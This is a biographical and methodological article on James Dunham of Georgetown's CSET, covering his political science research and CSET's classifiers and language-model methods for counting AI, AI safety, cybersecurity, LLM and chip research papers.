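# James Dunham and the measurement of AI research at Georgetown's CSET

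## From political science at MIT to the data team at CSET

James Dunham is a political scientist and data scientist who joined the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre in Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service, in spring 2019. He specialised there in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, and his main task was to automatically identify which of many millions of scientific papers concern artificial intelligence. Policy analysts count these papers to compare countries' AI research, and CSET reports that governments are looking for such metrics as technology competition between the United States and China intensifies. There is no agreed label for AI papers, so someone has to choose a rule for identifying them, and CSET warns that the choice affects the findings. Dunham did nearly all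 of this work with co-authors.

### Education and dissertation

Dunham holds a B.A. from the University of Wisconsin. According to his website, he received a master's degree in public administration from New York University (NYU) in 2012 and a Ph.D. in political science from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in fall 2018. On the site, he describes his technical focus as "measurement problems involving information extraction, entity linkage, and latent variables". He had already worked on all three at MIT.

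Charles Stewart III supervised the dissertation, *Dynamic responsiveness in the American states* (Dunham, 2018), which consists of three papers. One concerns California, where an independent commission had redrawn the electoral map and many state legislators suddenly faced voters with different policy preferences. Because the legislators hadn't chosen this change, it allowed a cleaner test than usual of whether politicians follow their constituents. Earlier studies had found that they do, but Dunham found little evidence that these legislators adjusted to their new voters. He took the result as a sign of how much strong parties and organised interests shape who gets elected and what legislatures do.

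The next paper is closer to the later work at CSET. In it, Dunham used supervised machine learning, which trains a model on examples labelled with the right answers, to find mentions of firms and interest groups in text. This task is called named entity recognition. A further step, entity resolution, matches each mention to a real organisation, so that "Calif. Teachers Assn." and "the California Teachers Association" (an invented example) count as one group. Together, these steps let researchers measure political activity from transcripts or legislative records too long to read in full.

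Dunham then used the method to study which groups engage with particular bills in state legislatures. State laws require groups to disclose only some of their activity, so research that relies on disclosures misses the rest. The text-based measure also picked up groups with fewer resources, especially citizen and issue organisations, whose legislative work did not appear in the disclosures.

### Estimating the opinions of groups

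A latent variable is a quantity that researchers cannot observe directly but infer from things they can observe. One example is "policy liberalism," which they can infer from people's answers to survey questions about issues such as abortion or affirmative action. Item-response theory (IRT) is a family of models for making such inferences. The models account for how readily each question draws liberal answers and how sharply it separates liberals from conservatives.

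Conventional IRT models first score each person and then average the scores, so they need many questions per person. Most historical polls asked only a few. In 2015 the political scientists Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw published a model that estimates each group's average directly, without scoring individuals. It still needs many questions per group, but these can come from different polls with different respondents.

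Dunham, Caughey and Warshaw turned this method into dgo, a free package for the statistical language R, with Dunham as first-named author and maintainer. According to the package's documentation, *Dynamic Estimation of Group-Level Opinion*, the model uses data from other groups to help estimate opinion in a group with few respondents, and data from surrounding years to help estimate opinion in a given year. The user puts the survey data into a standard format, then estimates either a latent trait from several questions or opinion on a single question. R Observatory, a site that tracks R packages, lists seven releases between May 2017 and July 2018.

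A worked example on the dgo website uses the answers of 23,632 people in California, Georgia, Louisiana and Massachusetts to five questions, from 2006 to 2010. The model estimates 60 group averages, one for each combination of three racial categories, four states and five years. The 2009 data contain answers to only two of the five questions, so the model has to rely on the other years. For Black Californians in 2006, it gives an average liberalism of 0.54, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.40 to 0.65. These numbers do little more than illustrate the output, because a statistic that should be very close to 1 when the simulation has settled went as high as 1.52 in this short run.

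Caughey, Dunham and Warshaw (2018) applied the model in a journal article, *The ideological nationalization of partisan subconstituencies in the American States*, using 249 policy questions from polls between 1946 and 2014, with responses from over a million Americans. They estimated the views of the average Democrat and the average Republican in every state and compared the trends with those among senators. Most scholars held that the parties in Congress had moved apart first and that voters had followed late and only partly. Caughey and colleagues thought this view rested on the wrong comparison, because senators answer to the voters of one state, and in particular to their own party's voters there.

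The raw answers showed a widening gap. By 2010, Democrats and Republicans in the same state differed by at least 30 percentage points in their support for conservative positions on each of economic, racial and social questions. But a raw gap can also grow because pollsters start to ask more divisive questions, even when nobody has changed their mind. The trend remained after the latent-variable model adjusted for the mix of questions. On economic issues, the average adjusted gap within a state had grown fourfold since 1946.

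The state people lived in also came to matter less to their views. In the 1950s Democrats and Republicans in Georgia held almost the same average views on race, and these were very different from the views of New Yorkers of either party. In the late 1950s party explained almost none of the variation in racial conservatism across these state-level party groups. By the 2000s party explained nearly all of that variation, compared with about 80 per cent among senators. On economic issues the share that party explained rose from 75 per cent around 1970 to over 95 per cent in 2010.

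These percentages describe averages, and individual voters remain much more mixed. Caughey and colleagues also had no common scale for senators and voters, so they could compare trends but not say firmly which side was more extreme. They could not tell from group averages how far people had changed their views and how far they had changed parties. Their model used a single dimension to describe opinion within each issue area, an assumption that Caughey and Elissa Berwick later relaxed in *Dynamic Multidimensional Scaling with Aggregate Data* (2025).

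Dunham worked mostly on the data and software in this line of research. In *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, an article on whether state policy follows public opinion, Caughey and Warshaw (2018) thank him among their research assistants.

### Elections, surveys and teaching

Dunham also co-wrote two articles on public opinion about how Americans vote. He studied attitudes to laws that require voters to show photo identification with Paul Gronke, William Hicks, Seth McKee and Charles Stewart. At the start of the 2000s, every demographic group in the study broadly favoured such laws. That consensus later weakened, and belief in the laws became close to party orthodoxy among Republicans while Democrats remained divided. He and Stewart also examined opinion on voting machines from 2012 to 2019. People tended to prefer whichever computer equipment they already used. They also generally preferred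 machines that record votes electronically to optical scanners and hand-counted paper, but this preference weakened towards the end of the period, most of all among people who followed the news closely.

At the MIT Election Lab, Dunham worked on open civic data, and his GitHub profile features the lab's collection of precinct-level results from the 2016 election. At MIT's Political Experiments Research Lab, he developed survey methods and wrote qsurvey, a toolkit for designing surveys and analysing their results on the commercial platform Qualtrics. In 2020–2021, when he was already at CSET, he also taught a quantitative research course at NYU as an adjunct assistant professor of public service.

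### The data team at CSET

Dunham arrived at CSET a few months after Georgetown founded it in 2019 to give decision-makers data-driven analysis of the security implications of new technologies. In a job advertisement, *Data Scientist*, CSET writes that its data team maintains the data infrastructure and makes the data usable through "extraction, classification, clustering, annotation, and entity resolution". Dunham had done several of these things in his dissertation, but with interest groups instead of universities and companies.

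CSET's team page listed him as a data scientist in January 2022. Snorkel AI, a company that sells tools for labelling training data, called him an NLP engineer in an undated speaker profile. The profile's photograph dates from about May 2023, so his title probably changed between those dates. His best-documented early project is the arXiv classifier, a model he and colleagues trained on papers from the preprint server arXiv to recognise AI research elsewhere. He also co-authored surveys of recent AI graduates and studies of research in Russia and China.

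By July 2026, CSET wrote that he "was an NLP Engineer" and no longer listed him on its *Our Team* page. Neither CSET nor his own website gives a departure date or a later position.

Dewey Murdick built the group that Dunham joined. Murdick, a physicist by training, had led science analytics at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, and had earlier run research programmes at IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. CSET hired him as its founding director of data science, and he later became executive director. In that post he led about 60 people, according to Georgetown University. In *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025), CSET announced that Toner, who had helped to shape its strategy since 2019, would succeed him on 2 September 2025. She was still interim director in April 2026, but CSET had dropped "interim" from her title by August.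 Murdick stayed at Georgetown as a professor of the practice and now works on AI in education.

Jennifer Melot, Catherine Aiken, Autumn Toney, Christian Schoeberl and Zachary Arnold are other colleagues who recur in Dunham's work or in related projects. Melot had supported work on human language technology at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a government-sponsored research centre. At CSET she was a senior software engineer who automated and scaled the data pipelines, and then became technical lead of the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), through which CSET publishes datasets and online tools. Arnold, a lawyer who had written on investment, immigration and AI safety as a CSET research fellow, led ETO and was responsible for its product strategy and analytic writing.

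Aiken, like Dunham, has a doctorate in political science. She ran CSET's surveys before she became director of data science and research, and she has testified before the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee on how to measure progress in American AI research. Toney and Schoeberl were both senior data research analysts. Toney came from computer security at the Naval Research Laboratory, and Schoeberl came from a master's programme in policy data analysis at Carnegie Mellon University. Of the five, only Aiken was still on the team page in July 2026.

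### How to score a method that finds papers

The team worked on bibliometrics, the study of research through counts of publications, citations, authors and institutions. CSET calls a paper "AI-relevant" if it develops or applies AI, and the analyst has to state the method used to decide which papers qualify. That method is often a classifier, a model that assigns items to categories. In this case, it labels a paper "AI" or "not AI" based on the title and abstract.

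A classifier can flag papers that do not belong to a category or miss papers that do. Precision is the share of flagged papers that belong to the category. Recall is the share of papers in the category that the classifier finds. If a collection contains 100 relevant papers and a classifier flags 80 papers, 60 of them correctly, its precision is 60/80, or .75, and its recall is 60/100, or .60.

The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

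F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × .75 × .60 / (.75 + .60) = .67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a method cannot get a high F1 by doing well on only one. A method that flagged every paper in a huge database would have perfect recall and almost no precision. The ordinary average of the two would be about one half, but its F1 would be close to zero.

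An analyst can't tell from an F1 score how far off a count will be. In the example, the analyst would report 80 papers where 100 exist, because the method wrongly includes 20 and misses 40. Had it flagged 100 papers and been right about 67 of them, its F1 would still be .67, but the total would be correct. Comparisons between countries can still be valid if these errors are about equally common in each country's papers. If the method misses a larger share of one country's papers than of another's, the ranking may be wrong.

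The arithmetic also depends on knowing which 100 papers are relevant, and nobody knows that for millions of papers. Researchers therefore calculate precision and recall on a smaller set of papers that already have labels, and any mistakes in those labels affect the scores.

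## Training a model to recognise AI research

CSET had no such labelled set for AI when the team started in 2019. In *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020) proposed instead using the subject tags that authors choose when they post a paper on arXiv, a repository where researchers share their work, usually before peer review. The team trained a model to predict these tags from titles and abstracts, then ran it on papers without tags.

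The obvious alternative was a list of keywords, but the publisher Elsevier had already found this difficult in its own study of AI research. Its team gathered 800,000 candidate terms from syllabi, patents, textbooks and news coverage, and cut them to 797. Outside experts still couldn't agree on a set that covered the field and excluded everything else. Elsevier then had its own staff score the terms, and asked the outside experts to label papers instead.

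A keyword list also works best on papers from around the time it was written. CSET drew up a list of 100 terms in early 2019, from "active learning" to "zero shot learning". Its F1 score was highest, at .61, on papers from that year and fell steadily for older ones.

Authors tag each new paper they submit to arXiv, so the tags keep up with the field. Editors review the tags, so Dunham and colleagues treated them as expert judgement. They counted a paper as AI-relevant if it had at least one of six tags: artificial intelligence, computation and language, computer vision, machine learning, multiagent systems, and robotics. Of the 1,060,321 papers submitted from 2010 to 2019, 107,380 qualified.

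Dunham and colleagues wanted a definition of AI that other analysts could break down and modify, and they did not claim that these six subjects were the right one. They advised checking how much a result depends on which subjects are included. Adding two borderline subjects, information retrieval and neural and evolutionary computing, would have made little difference. About 40 per cent of the papers filed mainly under either one already had one of the six tags, so including the rest would have added fewer than 4,000 papers.

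### Results on arXiv

The team used SciBERT, a language model already trained on the full text of 1.14 million scientific papers. SciBERT converts a title and abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar content. The team left SciBERT unchanged and trained a classifier on the embeddings, with the arXiv tags as the right answers. It used four-fifths of the papers for training, a tenth for evaluation during development and a tenth for the final test.

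| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET keywords | .76 | .43 | .55 |
| Adapted Elsevier method | .74 | .49 | .59 |
| SciBERT, any of the six subjects | .83 | .85 | .84 |
| SciBERT, language only | .86 | .86 | .86 |
| SciBERT, computer vision only | .87 | .81 | .84 |
| SciBERT, robotics only | .78 | .73 | .75 |
| SciBERT, machine learning only | .79 | .47 | .59 |

Most of SciBERT's advantage is in recall. The keyword list missed 57 per cent of the relevant papers and SciBERT missed 15 per cent. The comparison favours SciBERT somewhat, because it had learned from the same kind of tags that decided what counted as correct, whereas the keywords had not. The Elsevier method did learn from them. The team fed counts of Elsevier's 797 terms into a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and trained it on arXiv papers. This makes it an adaptation, and its score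 says little about how well Elsevier's original worked. (The paper's introduction gives this method an F1 of .66, but the reported precision and recall yield .59.)

Machine learning was the largest of the six subjects and had the lowest score. The model was usually right when it flagged a paper, but it missed more than half of the machine learning papers. Dunham and colleagues report the low recall without explaining it. One likely reason is arXiv's rule that authors who apply machine learning to another subject should generally make that subject the main one if its readers are the main audience. As a result, 43 per cent of the papers with a machine learning tag have a different main subject, and their abstracts may be mostly about that subject. This affects the combined model less, because a paper on machine learning for computer vision counts as relevant under either tag.

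The team reported no scores for the other two subjects. There were only 2,602 multiagent systems papers to train on. The artificial intelligence tag covers areas of AI, such as planning and theorem proving, that the other five subjects leave out, but more than half of its papers come from other subjects.

### Papers outside arXiv

CSET needed labels for much broader collections, starting with Web of Science, a commercial database with 26.7 million publications from the same decade. The team had no correct labels for these papers, so it could not calculate precision or recall. Instead, it compared the predictions with what particular journals and conferences publish.

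Most of the results were reassuring. The robotics model flagged 99 per cent of the articles in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics*, and the language model flagged 1 per cent of them. In *Computational Linguistics* the language model flagged 98 per cent and the robotics model 1 per cent. The models flagged almost no articles in astronomy. Oddly, the multiagent model flagged 39 per cent of articles in information and library science but only 28 per cent in computer science, a result Dunham and colleagues don't discuss. Checks like these can expose gross errors, but they can't show how many AI papers the models miss in journals that cover many fields.

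Dunham and colleagues also warned that relevant papers are probably rarer in Web of Science than in arXiv, where they make up about a tenth of the total. An illustration with invented collections shows why this matters. Suppose that 1,000 papers out of 10,000 are relevant. With a recall of .85 and a precision of .83, the model finds 850 of them and wrongly flags about 174 of the other 9,000, or 1.9 per cent. Now suppose that only 200 of the 10,000 are relevant and the error rates stay the same. The model finds 170 and wrongly flags about 190 of the other 9,800:

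precision = 170 / (170 + 190) = .47

An analyst would report 1,024 papers in the first collection when there are 1,000, and 360 in the second when there are 200.

The real drop may be smaller, because a marine biology paper is easier to tell apart from an AI paper than a statistics paper is. As a precaution, the team also ran the models only on Web of Science categories that overlap with arXiv's subjects. This left out much of the research that applies AI in fields such as agriculture and medicine, which the team said it wanted to cover later.

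### Four methods compared

In *Identifying AI Research*, Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023) retrained the classifier on newer arXiv papers and replaced SciBERT with SPECTER, a related model also trained on citations between papers. Precision rose to .89, recall to .87 and F1 to .88.

The new model may account for little of the gain in precision. AI papers made up 16 per cent of the new test set, compared with about 10 per cent in 2020. With that higher share, the old error rates would also have given a precision of about .89, by the arithmetic above. The two models also performed similarly in a later test. When Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024), in *AI on AI*, trained both on the same sample of arXiv papers, SciBERT had an F1 of .87 and SPECTER .88.

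Schoeberl and colleagues compared the retrained classifier with three other methods CSET had used. The first was an updated keyword list. The second used fields of study, which are topics that a program assigns by comparing a paper's text with text about each topic. It counted a paper as AI research if AI or machine learning was among the paper's three best matches in the relevant tier of topics. The third used clusters of papers that cite one another, and counted every paper in a cluster if most of them appeared to be about AI.

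They ran all four on 72.6 million publications in CSET's merged corpus, then on 88,305 papers from 13 leading AI conferences, and finally on arXiv.

| Method | Papers flagged in the merged corpus | Recall on conference papers | F1 on arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields of study | 2.72 million | 44% | .71 |
| Keywords | 2.49 million | 50% | .69 |
| Citation clusters | 1.73 million | 76% | .80 |
| arXiv classifier | 2.71 million | 81% | .88 |

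Together, the four methods flagged five million publications in the merged corpus, but only about 595,000 were flagged by all four. The classifier and the fields of study each flagged about 2.7 million papers, yet only 56 per cent of either set appeared in the other. The share of papers with an author at a Chinese institution ranged from 35 to 44 per cent, depending on the method.

The classifier's 81 per cent on the conference papers probably overstates its performance, because it had trained on many of the same papers, which researchers often post on arXiv. The cluster method isn't independent either, since it used the 2019 classifier's predictions to decide which clusters were about AI. Some papers at AI conferences also aren't AI research. One that the classifier "missed" measured trade on Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace, and had appeared at a conference on the World Wide Web.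 The results are most damaging for the keyword method, which did not find half of the papers in venues where AI should be easiest to spot.

Schoeberl and colleagues recommended the classifier for papers in English, but acknowledged that arXiv is a skewed sample of research, weighted heavily towards computer science, mathematics and physics. Papers in its AI categories were rare before about 2010. Authors at Chinese institutions contributed to 9 per cent of its papers, compared with 39 per cent in the merged corpus. The classifier also does not work on Chinese text, for which Schoeberl and colleagues recommended keywords, although they had not tested the Chinese keywords on Chinese papers.

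### GPT as an annotator

By 2024 a chatbot could label papers without training examples. Toney-Wails and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They gave the models titles and abstracts from arXiv and asked whether each paper belonged to AI research.

They tried nine prompts, which told the model to act as a reader, a researcher or an expert and gave more or less detailed instructions. The role hardly mattered. The instructions mattered a great deal for GPT-3.5, whose accuracy rose from between 76 and 79 per cent to about 92 per cent when the prompt told it to choose "AI" only if it was confident. GPT-4 reached 94 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for a SPECTER classifier trained on arXiv tags. (The paper's introduction credits both GPT models with 94 per cent, but its tables give 92 for GPT-3.5.)

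Accuracy, the share of all papers that a model labels correctly, makes these results look better than they are. Only about 16 per cent of the papers in the full arXiv dataset count as AI, so a program that labelled every paper "not AI" would be about 84 per cent accurate. GPT-4 may also have seen some of the papers and their tags during training. It correctly labelled 98 per cent of the papers tagged as artificial intelligence, and Toney-Wails and colleagues suspected that memorisation was part of the reason.

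They then had GPT label about 76,000 papers from OpenAlex, an open database that covers all of science, and trained a new SPECTER classifier on those labels. On papers from the 13 conferences, this classifier had an accuracy of 82 per cent, nine points higher than the classifier trained on arXiv tags.

That test contained only conference papers, all with "AI" as the correct label. Accuracy was therefore the same as recall, and a program that labelled everything AI would have scored 100 per cent. On a separate test with papers from all fields, the GPT-trained classifier had a recall of .92 but a precision of only .70, measured against GPT's own labels. This precision isn't comparable with the arXiv classifier's .89, because AI papers were much rarer in that test. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the GPT-trained classifier was better overall or just more likely to label papers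 as AI.

Part of its lead also comes from the definition. One of the largest gains, from 21 to 59 per cent, was at SIGIR, a conference on information retrieval. Dunham and colleagues had left out information retrieval and other borderline subjects in 2020, so a classifier that follows their definition should reject many of these papers.

### How researchers identify AI papers now

CSET still relies on the arXiv approach. ETO's *Documentation* for the merged corpus describes separate SPECTER models for AI, computer vision, language, robotics and cybersecurity. These models run on papers from 2010 onwards that have an English title or abstract. Any paper that the vision, language or robotics model flags also counts as AI. ETO uses a generative language model only for some newer topics, and tells users to treat all these labels as estimates.

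Some other researchers still use keyword lists despite the criticism. In *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025), Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov used 203 terms, some of them very broad, such as "virtual reality" and "objective function", to find 5.2 million AI papers in the database Scopus. They also ran a language model, Gemma 2, on the full text of more than 120,000 papers that acknowledged the use of supercomputers. Measured against Gemma's output, the keywords had a precision of .79 and a recall of .62, the same figures that CSET's list had against arXiv tags in 2023. They considered the language model more accurate, but kept the keywords for their main results because only keywords could cover the whole collection.

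In a smaller collection, people can check the matches by hand. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), a study of software engineering research, started with 2,009 keyword matches and removed 70 after a case-by-case review. Such a review catches papers that don't belong, but it can't recover those the keywords missed.

Other researchers use labels that a database already provides. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) follows an OECD rule and counts papers that OpenAlex tags as AI or machine learning. A paper on computer vision or speech recognition counts only if it also has one of those two tags. This makes the figures comparable with the OECD's but leaves out much applied work.

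Trained classifiers remain common too, though they learn from different examples. For *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Hao, Xu and colleagues trained BERT, the general language model on which SciBERT is based, on papers from AI journals and conferences. They used it to find natural scientists who use AI, and it flagged 310,957 of 41.3 million papers, with an F1 of .875 against expert labels. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reuses their classifier and compares it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two agreed almost completely on which papers were not AI, but Gemini accepted only 80 per cent of those the classifier had flagged.

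Combining methods can raise recall. In *An Ensemble Approach for Research Article Identification*, Lu, Tang and Zhou (2023) merged the results of SciBERT, keywords and a model based on Web of Science categories. They report a precision of .92 and a recall of .97 on 4,000 papers they had labelled by hand.

*DeepDiveAI* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2024) divided the work in a similar way to *AI on AI*. A small, fast model screened a large database, the language model Qwen2.5-Plus labelled a tenth of what remained, and a BERT classifier learned from those labels and sorted the rest. This produced a set of 4.4 million AI papers. On 1,963 computing papers labelled by experts, the final classifier found 99 per cent of the AI papers but also flagged as AI 63 per cent of the papers the experts had rejected.

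Running a large language model on every abstract is now feasible. For *When AI Meets Science* (2026), Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas ran Qwen2.5-7B on 227 million works from OpenAlex, which took about 92 hours on 96 graphics processors. The model first copied out the sentences about a study's methods, then listed the methods and labelled each one as AI or not. The two steps were meant to separate papers that use AI from papers that only discuss it, which a keyword search can't do. Compared with human coders, the model had a precision of .83 and a recall of .96 in recognising AI methods.

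The human coders agreed on whether a method was AI in only 75 per cent of cases, so a better model would not settle every dispute. A model also can't detect AI methods from an abstract that doesn't mention them. Castro-Torres and colleagues applied a similar procedure to the methods sections of some 348,000 articles in the journal *PLOS ONE* and found AI in 7.6 per cent of the articles, compared with the 2.1 per cent they had found using the abstracts.

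## Extending the method to AI safety, chips and other topics

The arXiv classifier depends on subject tags that authors choose. arXiv has no tag for AI safety or large language model development, so CSET needed other ways to find papers on these topics. CSET ran all its methods on the same collection of publications, the Merged Academic Corpus (MAC).

### The Merged Academic Corpus

No single database covers all published research, so CSET combines several. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus of over 260 million publications from six sources: Web of Science, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, the Lens, arXiv and Papers With Code. CSET has since dropped Web of Science to rely more on open data. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, this removed about 7 per cent of the publications,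 fairly evenly across regions and fields. The corpus has still grown to over 280 million publications.

The same paper often appears in several databases. CSET treats two records as one paper if they share two identifiers. At least one must be the title, abstract, list of citations or DOI (a permanent code for a publication), while the other can also be the year or the authors' surnames. Suppose a paper appears on arXiv in 2019 and in a conference volume in 2020. The year and DOI differ, but the title and surnames match, so CSET merges the records and keeps the earlier year. CSET also looks for records from the same year with almost identical titles and abstracts.

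*Multi-label Classification of Scientific Research Documents Across Domains and Languages* (Toney-Wails and Dunham, 2022) describes an earlier rule that required three matching identifiers out of six, which incomplete records often can't meet. The current rule instead risks merging different papers that share a title and a year. To reduce that risk, CSET ignores any title, abstract or DOI that occurs more than ten times, as a title like "Editorial" would. ETO reports that the team chose the rule after testing several versions on hand-checked pairs of records.

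The merged data still has gaps. About half the articles have no abstract, which leaves a classifier with only the title. A fifth have no author data, so they drop out of comparisons between countries. ETO also warns that data for the latest two years may be incomplete, and that much military and commercial research never becomes public.

Where author data exist, someone still has to match name variants such as "Google UK" to an organisation and a country. This is the entity resolution problem from Dunham's dissertation, and ETO lists him among the people who worked on it for the corpus. A new system in the 2025 update added more than 3.5 million country affiliations. It also corrected wrong ones, which lowered some publication counts.

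Coverage of China has worsened. In 2022 the corpus included the China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a large database of Chinese scholarship, and contained over 44 million documents in Chinese. ETO and many other organisations outside China can no longer access some of the journals that earlier versions covered. CSET's topic classifiers could never label papers without an English title or abstract. They now also miss papers with an English title or abstract if those papers appear only in the inaccessible journals. ETO therefore advises particular caution with figures on Chinese authors, funders and research organisations.

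### A classifier for AI safety

AI safety has no standard journal or repository category, so the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) wrote its own definition with help from CSET's analysts. It defines AI safety research as work focused on making AI systems perform their intended functions in real-world conditions with "minimal adverse side effects".

The paper's main subject has to bear directly on this aim. A paper on methods for making AI systems follow utilitarian values would probably count, but an essay arguing that utilitarian ethics is the best theory, and that AI developers should therefore favour it, probably would not. Research on how systems cope with inputs designed to fool them fits the definition, while a new training technique that makes AI more accurate in general does not, even though accuracy can help with safety.

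The definition also covers explainability, unwanted bias and systems that work with people. For instance, a study of racial bias in a credit-scoring program would count. ETO made the definition broad on purpose and acknowledges that people mainly concerned about AI's longer-term risks may have a different body of research in mind.

ETO staff then read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 papers and marked each as relevant to AI safety or not. Other CSET researchers, using the same written definition, independently marked 256 of these papers and agreed with the ETO staff on 75 per cent of them.

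The team used weak supervision to get more training data than people could label by hand. This method produces labels from many imperfect rules, written as short programs called labelling functions. One function might label a paper "AI safety" if the abstract contains "adversarial example", and another might label it "not AI safety" if it appeared before a certain year (both examples are invented). A function gives no label when its rule doesn't apply.

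The team added 15,000 unlabelled AI papers to the annotated ones. It used 15 per cent of the combined set to develop the rules, 15 per cent for validation and the rest for training. It kept only rules with a precision of at least 74 per cent on the development papers. Of the final 83 rules, 69 relied on particular words, venues or dates, and 14 on groups of papers with similar text.

At least one rule applied to 99 per cent of the development papers, and the average paper received about five labels. The rules gave conflicting labels to roughly a tenth of the papers. The team used Snorkel Flow, a commercial product from Snorkel AI, to combine the labels into a single "weak" label for each paper. It then trained a logistic regression model, a simple kind of classifier, on these weak labels. Such a model can learn from words that are common in safety papers but absent from the rules.

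The classifier identified AI safety research in the validation papers with a precision of .73, a recall of .80 and an F1 of .76. ETO also reports a score of .825, which averages the F1 for safety papers with the higher F1 for all other papers.

At these error rates, an analyst would report about 109 safety papers for every 100 that exist. The overcount may be larger across all AI research, because safety papers are probably rarer there than in the validation set. ETO chose papers for annotation because they might concern safety, and took some from safety-related conferences and workshops.

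ETO credits the classifier to the team, not to any one person. Dunham's own role in weak supervision at CSET is clearest from a conference talk, *Lessons From a Year with Snorkel*, probably given in June 2023. According to its programme entry, Dunham drew on the experience of about six project teams. CSET had hoped Snorkel would relieve recurring bottlenecks in its machine learning projects and help data scientists work with subject experts. The talk also covered the obstacles to adopting Snorkel and the problems that remained.

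Snorkel Flow can suggest labelling functions automatically. In *How Georgetown University’s CSET uses Snorkel Flow to build NLP applications* (2022), published by Snorkel AI, which sells the product, Dunham says that these suggestions delivered "what was a full day's work with open source in a few minutes". The company also reports that the precision of a CSET model rose from 77 to 85 per cent when the team switched from Snorkel's free research code to Snorkel Flow. It does not name the model's topic. The safety classifier's precision was lower, at 73 per cent.

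### Counts of AI safety research

The Emerging Technology Observatory gives these figures for English-language AI safety papers from 2019 to 2024:

| Country | Papers | Share of world total | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 48.1 |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 35.5 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 32.3 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 37.8 |
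| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 13.0 |

A paper with authors in two countries counts for both. The shares imply a world total of about 56,000 papers, some of which have no information on the authors' countries. The American lead is similar among the most-cited papers, of which the United States has 30 per cent and China 16 per cent.

A 2026 count that defined AI safety more narrowly gave a very different result. The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash sorted every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, by title and abstract. Papers mainly about fairness, truthfulness or explainability went into separate categories. Only 585 papers from 2019 to 2024, or 1.9 per cent of all those accepted, were classed as safety papers.

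Much of the gap between 585 and 56,000 exists because three conferences publish a small fraction of AI research. The trends also differ. The conference count rose about fortyfold, from 9 papers in 2019 to 370 in 2024, while the conferences grew little more than threefold. Over the same period, ETO's count for China grew less than fivefold, and its count for the United States did not double. ETO's counts probably grew more slowly because many researchers already worked on bias and explainability in 2019, and ETO counts their papers as safety research. Anyone who cites the growth of AI safety research therefore needs to state which definition they are using.

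### Cybersecurity, language models and chips

Aiken and colleagues added three more topics that change quickly, matter to policymakers and do not fit neatly into one discipline. arXiv has a tag for cybersecurity, so they used it to train a SPECTER model, as the team had done for AI.

They used two prompts in sequence with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to identify papers relevant to the development of large language models (LLMs) or to chip design and fabrication. Gemini first summarized a paper's motivation, research problem and methods in one sentence, based on the title and abstract. It then used this summary to classify the paper as relevant to LLM development, to chips or to neither. People labelled a small set of papers to help develop the prompts and a larger random sample to evaluate them. This required far fewer labelled papers than training a classifier would have.

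| Topic | Method | Papers found since 2010 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Model trained on arXiv tags | 507,828 | .80 | .75 | .77 |
| LLM development | Gemini prompts | 58,764 | .88 | 1.00 | .93 |
| Chip design and fabrication | Gemini prompts | 1,198,381 | .86 | .73 | .79 |

The recall of 1.00 for LLM development warrants some caution. These papers are rare, so a random sample may contain only a handful, and Aiken and colleagues do not report how many theirs contained. CSET also has Gemini classify only a preselected part of the corpus. A paper can count as LLM research only if the AI classifier has flagged it, and as chip research only if chemistry, engineering, physics or materials science is among its three best-matching disciplines.

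For chips, the scores suggest that the count is too low. If 86 per cent of the flagged papers are correct, and these make up 73 per cent of all chip papers, the true number is:

1,198,381 × .86 / .73 ≈ 1.41 million

This assumes that the error rates in the sample hold for the whole corpus.

### Scoring papers by field of study

Analysts often need finer distinctions, such as whether an AI paper is about machine translation or reinforcement learning. To make these distinctions, CSET scores papers against a hierarchy of fields that it adapted from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database that Microsoft closed at the end of 2021.

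Toney-Wails and Dunham worked with 313 fields, of which 19 were broad disciplines such as biology and the rest were narrower. They had no correctly labelled papers to train on. Instead, they took the Wikipedia article on each field, added the titles and abstracts of the research it cites, and converted all this text into an embedding. They did the same with the title and abstract of each paper, then calculated the cosine similarity of the two:

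cos(f, d) = (f · d) / (‖f‖ ‖d‖)

Here f is the field's embedding and d is the paper's. The top line multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two embeddings. For example, an invented paper might have the embedding (3, 4) and two fields the embeddings (4, 3) and (5, 0), all with a length of 5. The paper's similarity to the first field is (12 + 12) / 25 = .96, and to the second it is (15 + 0) / 25 = .60, so the first field is the better match. Dividing by the embeddings' lengths keeps a field from scoring higher just because its Wikipedia article is longer.

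Toney-Wails and Dunham calculated two similarity scores and averaged them. One used embeddings of 250 numbers from fastText, a program that learns the meanings of words from the contexts they appear in. The other used TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are frequent in one document but rare in others.

Wikipedia links articles on the same subject across languages, so the team could also score papers in Chinese without translating anything. The Chinese results were weaker. Chemistry appeared similar to economics, and history to physics.

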